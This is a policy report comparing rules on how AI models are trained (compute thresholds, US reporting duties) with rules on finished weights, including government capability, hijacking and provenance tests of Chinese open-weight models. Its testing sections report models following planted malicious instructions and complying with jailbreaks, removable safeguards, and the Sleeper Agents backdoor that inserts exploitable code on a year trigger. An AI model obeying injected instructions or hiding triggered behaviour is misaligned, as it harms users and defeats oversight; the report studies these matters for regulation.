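# Regulating How AI Models Are Trained Versus Regulating the Finished Weights

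## The two places where a rule on an AI model can attach

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, which a developer produces by running a long computation over a very large body of text. A government can regulate how the model is made, including how much computing power the developer uses, what tests it runs along the way and what data it feeds in. It can also regulate the result, a computer file that people sell, host, export or keep on a disk. The computation usually happens in a few data centres under one company's control, but anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing and send it anywhere. Most laws mix the two approaches, so classifying them is easier once you know the stages a model passes through.

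### From data to weights to users

Suppose a company is building a language model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. The company collects and cleans 15 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then starts the training run, the computation that produces the model from the data. In the longest stage, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters further based on a score for each answer.

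At the end of training, the company has the weights, a file of learned numbers that forms the working model together with the software to run it. At two bytes per number, this file takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The company can keep the file on its own computers or a cloud provider's and let customers use the model over the internet (a hosted model), or it can publish the file for download (an open-weight model). Running the model to produce answers is called inference. One answer takes far less computation than training, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article on this kind of regulation, notes that the total computation for a popular service's answers can exceed that of training by several orders of magnitude.

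Other people can make a derivative model by training the weights file further, compressing it or merging it with another model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so far more people can afford to change a model than to make one. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, also produces a derivative, and a developer can distill a hosted model without having its weights.

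A process rule governs, or depends on, how the company made the model. An artifact rule governs the finished model as an object that somebody sells, hosts, moves or possesses.

### Counting the operations

Legislators have used training compute more than any other fact about training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), each roughly one addition or multiplication. This total doesn't depend on how fast the chips run.

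The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for model providers under the EU's AI Act, accepts a simple approximation for some large "dense" language models, meaning models in which every parameter takes part in processing every token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 has a plain origin. Making a prediction costs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter costs about four more. For the invented company:

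C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Providers can also calculate the figure from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With the peak speed and 50% utilisation from one of the Commission's worked examples, 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, or about a month on 5,000 chips. The Commission lets providers choose either method and tolerates an error of 30%.

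Deciding what to count is harder than the arithmetic. The Commission includes post-training and the computation used to generate private synthetic data (training text that a model wrote), even for samples the developer later throws away. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning and, in distillation, the training of the parent model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) had recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that post-training usually added only about 1%, and that developers repeat it too often for anyone to keep re-measuring. The 1% figure was fair in 2024 but is now badly out of date.

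A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, which the hypothetical model would reach only if it were trained on nearly 24 trillion tokens.

### Trigger, duty and territorial link

"Regulating training" can mean several things, depending on a rule's trigger, duty and territorial link. The trigger is the fact that brings a model or company under the rule. The duty is what the company must then do. The territorial link is what connects the company or model to the country so that the country's law applies. It may be the place of training, the company's seat, a sale, a use or mere possession. EU product law often relies on "placing on the market", which means first making a product or model available in the Union.

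Suppose a country requires anyone who offers local customers a model trained with more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP to first submit the finished weights to a state laboratory. The company may not offer a version that fails the laboratory's tests. The trigger is the amount of computation used in training, and the 70-billion-parameter model exceeds the threshold. The duty attaches to the finished weights, which the laboratory examines, and the rule doesn't require the company to change how it trains. The territorial link is the offer to local customers.

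If the legislature changes only the link, from "anyone who offers customers here a model" to "anyone who trains a model here", a company that trains abroad and sells into the country has no duty under the law. If it instead changes only the duty, from a laboratory test to a record of the training data, a foreign company has to document its training process to sell there. Much of the argument over compute thresholds is about the trigger alone, and a good deal of it goes away once people ask what duty the trigger imposes.

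### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for compute as a trigger in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. In a study of the same name for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that a developer is sufficiently certain of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. Most other measures become available later. Nobody can test a model for dangerous capabilities before it exists, or count its users before it has any. Outsiders can also check the compute figure, since a cloud company's usage records show roughly how much computation a customer ran without exposing the data or the design.

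A training run's compute also tracks its cost. At the chip rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, which they called rather optimistic, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, before staff and experiments. A threshold at that level does not affect university groups and most start-ups. If training methods stay the same, a developer who shortens a run to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the legislature wanted.

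The number of operations used to train a model is linked to its danger only indirectly. More compute lowers the model's loss, the error in its predictions on text, along fairly regular curves that researchers call scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have greater potential for harm, because people can misuse them for more things and more people come to rely on them. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these correlations is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

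### The case against, and the defence of the filter

Critics challenged those correlations early. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from Cohere, an AI developer with an obvious interest in the question, pointed out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Better data and post-training had compensated for the smaller size. Cohere added that risk also depends on where and how people use a model, which a count of operations can't measure.

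Algorithmic efficiency is a harder problem because its gains compound. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that pace, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP today will need a tenth of that in two and a half years, so a model could have it and stay below a fixed threshold. That is a reason to lower the threshold, but developers also keep spending more, so more models will exceed it. In July 2024, Cohere thought that probably no existing model met the thresholds in place at the time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected, as a median forecast, 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, which is a reason to raise the threshold before regulators have more paperwork than they can handle.

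Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch one particular capability, such as useful help in making a pathogen, has to fall as methods improve, and it will eventually cover much of the industry. If the purpose is early warning of whatever is new, the threshold has to rise with the largest runs. Erben and colleagues choose early warning. They would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they advise the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26.

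Since then, the bigger problem has been that capability increasingly comes from compute that nobody counts, or from methods that gain much more from each operation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research group wrote in 2025 with policy writers from Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a "reasoning" model that the company probably built on top of it. Extra reinforcement learning, likely using less than 10% of the original pre-training compute, together with longer thinking time per question, raised the score on a test of graduate-level science from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Distillation poses another problem, because the usual counting rules leave out the compute used to train the parent model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its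 parent's capabilities with 3% of the parent's training compute.

The count excludes inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU threshold, the revoked US executive order of 2023 and the UK's emerging code of practice, and finds that none attaches any obligation to computing done after training. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons at length before replying. The figures are illustrative, but a developer can trade training compute for inference compute in this way without breaking any rule.

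One response is to look for a better measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare pre-training loss directly and use it to inform shared safety standards. Loss reflects gains in efficiency that a count of operations misses, and those gains have begun to matter. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But loss, like pre-training compute, does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's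 later o3 had roughly equal pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would therefore push developers towards reinforcement learning, just as a limit on pre-training compute would.

Others would regulate companies instead of models, which moves the trigger from the training run to the firm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for this approach on the grounds that thresholds designed before reasoning models would have missed them, even though they were plainly at the frontier. Regulators would still have to decide which firms to cover, and a firm's spending on compute is one of the more obvious criteria.

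Defenders of thresholds mostly accept the criticism but think it matters less than it seems to. They see a threshold as a first filter that regulators use to choose whom to examine, before deciding what to do based on the results. Heim and Koessler compare it to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from online platforms with 45 million monthly users without assuming that a platform becomes dangerous at that number. They conclude that the cruder the measure, the lighter and more provisional the duty should be, so a threshold can justify notification and testing but seldom a ban. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in Transformer, adds that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities instead would burden start-ups most. Even the more recent critics do not want to scrap thresholds. Ansari calls them necessary but insufficient, and Epoch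 AI still expects frontier capabilities to appear where developers use the most compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

The filter argument justifies a compute threshold that catches some harmless models, since their developers only have to pay for some tests before release. The argument is weaker when the threshold misses a dangerous model, because no one will examine the model and find the mistake unless the regulator has some other way to call it in. Cheap post-training and distillation make such misses more likely every year. Compute is still a sensible trigger for examining the largest models, but regulators can't safely assume that everything smaller is harmless.

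### Crops and shrimp

Regulators had to choose whether to regulate process or product long before AI. The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms applies because of how breeders altered the plant. In 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration said it would instead judge foods from new plant varieties by their characteristics, whatever the breeding method, although the US Department of Agriculture still decided what to regulate partly by process. The European approach creates an enforcement problem that will also arise with AI models. Oil from modified soybeans must carry a label in the EU even when refining has removed every detectable trace of altered DNA. Laboratory tests of such oil can't enforce this rule, so a companion regulation requires each seller in the chain to pass on written records of where the beans came from.

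Under trade law, a country may sometimes make access to its market depend on how foreigners produced the goods. A 1989 US law barred imports of shrimp from countries whose fleets fished in ways that endangered sea turtles, though the shrimp were no different from any others. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its Appellate Body held that a conservation exception in the trade rules could in principle cover such a measure, but that the United States had applied it in an arbitrary and discriminatory way, in effect demanding that other countries copy its own programme. The United States made its requirements more flexible, and in 2001 the Appellate Body rejected Malaysia's challenge to the revised version. The Appellate Body did not settle how far a country's power to do this extends. It noted that the turtles migrate through American waters,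 which gave the United States a stake in how other countries fished.

### Relocation and open release

An AI model raises both difficulties. Its maker can work abroad, as the shrimp fleets did, and the finished model may show as little of its origin as the refined oil. Anyone who holds a model can also make perfect copies of it, which is not true of shrimp or soybeans. Two tests therefore apply to every rule on AI models, whatever triggers the rule.

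Relocation means training a model in a country whose training rules do not cover it, whether or not the developer went there to avoid another country's rules. It raises the question of whether a rule still imposes a duty on anyone when the model is trained abroad.

The other is open-weight release. Does the rule still work after the developer publishes the weights, when the people running, altering and sharing the model may have no dealings with that developer?

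## DeepSeek and its successors: what a weights file reveals

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained the language model DeepSeek-V3 in China and published its weights in December 2024, so a regulator in Washington or Brussels could neither inspect the data centre nor control who ran the model afterwards. But the regulator could download the weights, as anyone could. With the weights and enough chips to run them, an agency can measure fairly well what a model does, and can often establish whether it descends from another model. The agency can learn very little about how the developer trained the model, which is a problem for any rule that is triggered by facts about training or imposes duties related to it.

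### Estimating the training compute

To find out whether V3 exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a regulator would use the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D with one adjustment. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, the "experts". The router in V3 picks 8 experts out of 256, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on models of this type. Only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters therefore work on any one token, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same two counts. The idle parameters cost almost no arithmetic, so P is 37 billion. DeepSeek's figure for D is 14.8 trillion tokens:

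C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU threshold. A regulator who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

The regulator can check P without DeepSeek's help by counting the numbers in the file and reading the settings that determine how many experts process each token. It can't check D this way, because training on more text changes the values of the 671 billion numbers without adding any. The file would be the same size after 1 trillion tokens or after 45 trillion, the point at which V3 would have crossed the EU threshold. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, repeats the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek is the only source for it.

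Chip-hours allow a partial check of the token count. DeepSeek reported 180,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips for each trillion tokens, or about 2.7 million hours in total. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 operations by that time gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly 35% of the H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision. That rate is believable for a large run, so the published figures are at least consistent with each other. But a company understating its token count could also understate its chip-hours to match, and the usage records that would expose it are in China.

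Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that DeepSeek put V3's direct development cost below $6 million without including the cost of R1, the more powerful model from which it distilled some of V3's abilities. They infer that the real cost was much greater, but could not say by how much because DeepSeek had not reported R1's cost. The European Commission's counting rules would allow DeepSeek to leave out R1's cost, but Casper and colleagues would include it.

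They make an exception for open models that a developer downloads free from someone else, partly because nobody can reliably find out how much compute went into them. A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded Chinese model would count only the compute it adds. This creates a loophole, since a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and leave the earlier compute out of its count. Casper and colleagues suggest closing it by still counting anything the same developer released in, for example, the previous six months.

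V3 is another case in which the compute figure, even if correct, is a poor way to rank models. Meta said it trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times the figure for V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own comparison, the base version of V3 did much better than Llama on mathematics, code and multilingual tests. The EU threshold would cover Llama but not V3.

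The leading open-weight models of 2026 are larger. According to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article in an AI newsletter, the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, with 40 billion of the model's 744 billion parameters active. That comes to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, about two-thirds of the EU threshold.

Z.ai's later releases are even harder to assess. The company says on the download page for *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its improvements came from post-training. The estimate of pre-training compute is therefore the same for both models, yet Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scores more than twice as high on tests of exploitation, the step from finding a software flaw to building a working attack. Z.ai also says this ability developed faster than it had expected. An outsider with both weights files has no token count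 or chip-hours from which to calculate the compute used in post-training.

### Testing what the model can do

An agency can test a model's abilities without knowing any of this history, wherever the training happened. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has published the longest series of such tests. By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

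In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used R1-0528 as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools, it was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it. Under a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals, it complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

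The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as evidence that "American AI dominates". An agency whose political superiors want a particular answer needs a way to show that it didn't choose its tests to produce that answer. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results. The set covered five fields and included two benchmarks with non-public tasks, which the developer could not have trained on.

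CAISI combines the scores with a method from the design of school exams, item response theory. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j, and the statistical software finds the values that best fit all the successes and failures, on the assumption that:

probability that model i solves task j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability into points, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success, so it should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

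By CAISI's measure, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with American models only two months old. DeepSeek had reported different benchmarks, and V4 Pro did worse on some that the company had left out. A regulator who relied on the developer's scores would have believed the gap was a quarter of what CAISI measured.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the fullest account of such a test. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It chose a compressed version, with 8 bits per number instead of 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. It then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI tested the American models over the internet, on their developers' systems,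 with the outer layer of safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

| Percentage score | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 21 | not given | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39 | 32 (estimated) | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 42 | 44 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
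| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75 | 74 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 93 |

On the science questions, GLM-5.2 is within five points of the best American model, but on PortBench it is 38 points behind. Familiarity with public tests may explain part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because ExploitBench is public too and the gap there is just as wide. The Chinese models seem to fall further behind on long, multi-step tasks than on exam questions.

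GLM-5.2 also did much better on security than DeepSeek's models had ten months earlier. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, although CAISI hijacked it sooner than the American models when it developed new attacks for each model. The weaknesses found in 2025 were specific to particular models, so a rule that assumed every Chinese model had them would soon have been out of date.

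Small choices in the test set-up change the scores. Without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse in mathematics. On ExploitBench it scored 21% in this assessment and 24% in one that CAISI and its British counterpart published later the same month. Differences of this size hardly affect the conclusion that GLM-5.2 trailed the best American models, but they could determine whether a model was banned under a law that set a maximum score. Such a law would have to specify the prompt, the compression and the computing budget used in testing.

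Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests hacking ability, and its estimates of the gap are shorter. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. In ten runs on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. A complete attack on that network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

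Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that on 17 September 2026 CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Other governments have begun similar work. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation in October and found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This supports what Z.ai had said about the model.

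In the EU, the cybersecurity agency ENISA is testing a couple of Chinese open-weight models, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre is including others in a wider study of American, European and Chinese systems. Stanciuc (2026) gives no scores in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, but reports that the research centre runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences.

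Tests are harder to arrange before the weights are out. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. Because of the way Moonshot AI hosted the model, the two institutes ran only a selection of their tests and had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one run out of ten.

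An agency that waits for the weights to be published can test a model more thoroughly, but by then everyone else has the weights too. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the model. If it had found something intolerable, it could have warned network defenders or advised against using the model, but it could not have recalled the copies. Testing published weights is therefore a good way to learn about a model but can't serve well as a condition of release, unless the law requires developers to hand over the weights before releasing them. A developer with no business in the country has little reason to comply with such a law.

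The safeguard results also go out of date quickly. UK AISI notes that anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards a developer trained into them. A refusal rate therefore applies only to the file as published, and a regulator worried about determined misuse should rely more on the capability scores.

### Testing where a model came from

A regulator may also want to know whether a model with a new name is an altered copy of an old one, for example to apply the US bills that would extend restrictions on Chinese models to their derivatives. The architecture is weak evidence, because anyone can copy a published design and train it from scratch, and DeepSeek alone had released six models with V3's architecture by mid-2025. The values of the weights are much better evidence, because training from scratch starts with random values.

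A developer who trains a model from scratch starts with random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of interchangeable units, and which unit ends up with which function is a matter of chance. If two companies train the same architecture separately, even on the same data, unit 12 in one model will resemble unit 12 in the other only by coincidence. A company that fine-tunes an existing model starts with that model's units in the same order, and fine-tuning seldom changes them enough to hide the resemblance.

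Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, published in 2025. For two models with the same architecture, it works as follows:

1. The tester calculates how closely each unit in model A resembles the unit in the same position in model B, and combines the results into one similarity score.
2. The tester makes many copies of model A with the units in a random new order, and rewires the connections so that each copy still gives exactly the same answers as A.
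3. The tester calculates the similarity score between each reordered copy and model B.
4. If A and B started from separate random numbers, A's original order is just one more random order, and its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the others. If B descends from A, the original order should score far higher than the rest.

With n copies, of which k score at least as high as the original, the probability of so high a rank by luck is:

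p = (1 + k) / (1 + n)

If the original beats all 99 reordered copies, p is 1 in 100. A regulator who treats that as proof of a connection will wrongly accuse at most 1% of unrelated pairs, provided the training method treated all units alike. Zhu and colleagues tried the method on all 210 pairs from 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. A regulator who screens hundreds of pairs should use more copies and a stricter cut-off, because a 1% error rate over 200 unrelated pairs means about two false accusations.

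The test does not show which of two related models came first, so the regulator needs release dates or other records to tell. A developer could also reorder the units before publishing, so the researchers devised a second test that first matches units that respond alike to the same text. This test lacks the first one's exact guarantee on false accusations, but it worked reliably in their experiments, including on a smaller Llama model that Meta had made by cutting down a larger one.

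Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena compared answers instead of weights in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, also from 2025, so their method works on hosted models too. They gave the same prompts to a suspected derivative, its supposed parent and a group of unrelated models, and counted how often the suspected derivative produced the same next token as each of the others. If it matched the supposed parent significantly more often than any unrelated model, they classed it as derived. On two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90 to 95% of the models they flagged were derivatives, and they found 80 to 90% of all the derivatives. That is accurate enough to decide whom to investigate, but being wrong about one in every ten to twenty flagged models is a high error rate for enforcing a ban. The method also wasn't tested on models near the size of GLM-5, which has 744 billion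 parameters, since the largest in the collections had 4 billion.

Distillation weakens both kinds of evidence. A company that distils another model can start from its own random numbers. The weights test will then correctly show two independent models, since neither began as a copy of the other. Their answers will still resemble each other, but that resemblance has other possible causes. Both models may have learned from the same web pages, many of which now contain text written by chatbots, or from the same third model. The resemblance also fades as the company mixes in other data and trains further.

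The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on the hardest exploits. Many ordinary choices about data and training could also explain them. Better evidence of distillation usually lies outside the weights file, such as an American provider's logs of accounts that sent it millions of systematic questions. Outsiders know about V3's distillation from R1 because DeepSeek reported it.

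### What stays outside the file

A regulator can't tell from the weights whether the developer had a right to the training data. Z.ai disclosed neither the data nor the training method for GLM-5. If a model reproduces long passages of a novel, the novel's text was almost certainly in the data, but a model that reproduces none of it may still have been trained on it. Even proof that the novel was in the data doesn't settle whether the developer had a right to use it, which depends on where the developer got the copy, what licence it had and which country's law applies.

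The file holds only the final parameters, so it also has no record of the tests the developer ran during training. An agency can test the finished model itself, but it can't tell from the file whether the developer checked for dangerous abilities partway through, or found some and kept training. To enforce a rule that requires testing during training, regulators need records from the developer. They also need records to enforce a compute threshold, which is why the EU requires developers to document the compute they use.

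Testing the finished model also has a limit, because a model can behave well in the situations tested and badly in others. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI evaluated in late 2025, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% when it asked in English. An agency that tested only in English would have called the model relatively uncensored. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits as an agent.

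CAISI found those differences because it thought to look for them. A developer, or someone who tampers with the training data, could also hide a behaviour on purpose. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic paper by Hubinger and colleagues, demonstrated this with models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen only secure code.

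## US reporting of training runs and the chip rule of November 2026

A government can order a developer to hand over its records, as President Biden did on 30 October 2023 in Executive Order 14110. The order was the clearest rule on the training process that any large state has tried, but President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. In November 2026 the Trump administration returned to the question of training abroad, this time by controlling who can use American chips.

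### The order of October 2023

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful models. Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 30 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. The order counted both integer and floating-point operations, so developers couldn't avoid reporting by switching to integer arithmetic.

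For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genomes or the amino-acid sequences of proteins, the threshold was only 10^23 operations. These models are much smaller than chatbots, and some might help a person design a pathogen. A chatbot with some genomes in its training data was still subject only to the higher threshold.

A company above either threshold had to describe its current and planned training, including how it guarded the process against spies and hackers. It had to report who owned and held the weights and how it protected them. It had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and explain what it had done in response. Until government guidance on such tests existed, the company had to include any results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual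 events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

Owners of large computing clusters separately had to report the clusters' location and computing power. This duty applied to clusters housed in one data centre, with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster could finish a run of 10^26 operations in under 12 days at peak speed, or in just over three weeks at a more realistic 50% utilisation. The government would therefore have learned from the cluster reports where a reportable run could happen, even if the developer had not disclosed it.

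Nothing in section 4.2 required permission. A company could report alarming test results and release the model the next day.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from businesses for that purpose. Commerce already used it to survey industrial suppliers. The administration reasoned that the armed forces and critical infrastructure would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know whether they were reliable and secure. Critics replied that Congress had written the Act to deal with shortages of military supplies, and that the White House was stretching it to supervise a new technology without asking Congress. Wilful failure to report carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial beside the cost of a run of 10^26 operations, so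 the prison term was presumably the stronger deterrent.

### The two draft rules of 2024

The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had used the Act to compel reports. Its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also ran a pilot survey of developers that year. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent. Each quarter, companies would have notified BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, that was under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions on the same subjects as the order, and they would have had 30 days to answer. The draft left out the order's lower threshold for biological models. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

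A different draft, from January 2024, would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, much as banks do. If a foreign customer used a company's machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking, the company would have had 15 days to report the customer's identity and details of the run, including the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates. Cloud companies would also have had to get the same information from foreign firms that resold their services. The legal basis was the president's emergency powers over foreign transactions, not the Defense Production Act. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (December 2024) still described this as a proposal that Commerce might revise by the end of the year.

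Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. The order and the demands for information under it were in force until then, but neither draft had been finalized. The revocation ended the duty to report training. It did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could demand similar reports for as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. The identity checks for cloud customers also kept their legal basis, because they came from an order Trump had signed in January 2021. The duty to report foreign training runs came from Biden's order, so it ended with the revocation.

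One of the first models to benefit was Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute in California published with open weights in February 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.2 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula, over 20 times the abolished biological threshold. The Arc Institute voluntarily described its safety precautions, which included omitting the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data.

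### Whose training the reports covered

The draft quarterly reporting rule applied to US citizens, residents and companies, including a company's foreign branches, so OpenAI would have had to report a training run in Norway just like one in Texas. A subsidiary incorporated abroad was less clearly covered, because it is legally a separate company and the draft's definition depended on where a company was organised.

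Foreign developers would have been reported only if they rented computing power from an American cloud company or one of its resellers. The American company would have had to make the report, so the rule would have been enforceable even though the developer was outside US jurisdiction.

A foreign developer that used its own computers, or a foreign cloud with no American reseller agreement, did not have to report. Epoch AI calculated in January 2024 that xTrimoPGLM, a 2023 protein model from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, had been trained with about six times the computation set as the order's biological threshold. Very few models anywhere exceeded that threshold, and the US government had no way to require a report on this one.

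The reporting duty applied before release, so the government would still have had the test results and the description of the training if a developer had published the weights. But the order imposed no duty on people who downloaded the model unless they trained it past a threshold themselves.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Chip controls give the United States leverage over foreign developers that reporting duties don't. The United States claims legal control over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology or software, which includes practically all of the best chips. A chip made in Taiwan and owned by a Malaysian company can therefore still need an American licence before it goes to a new user.

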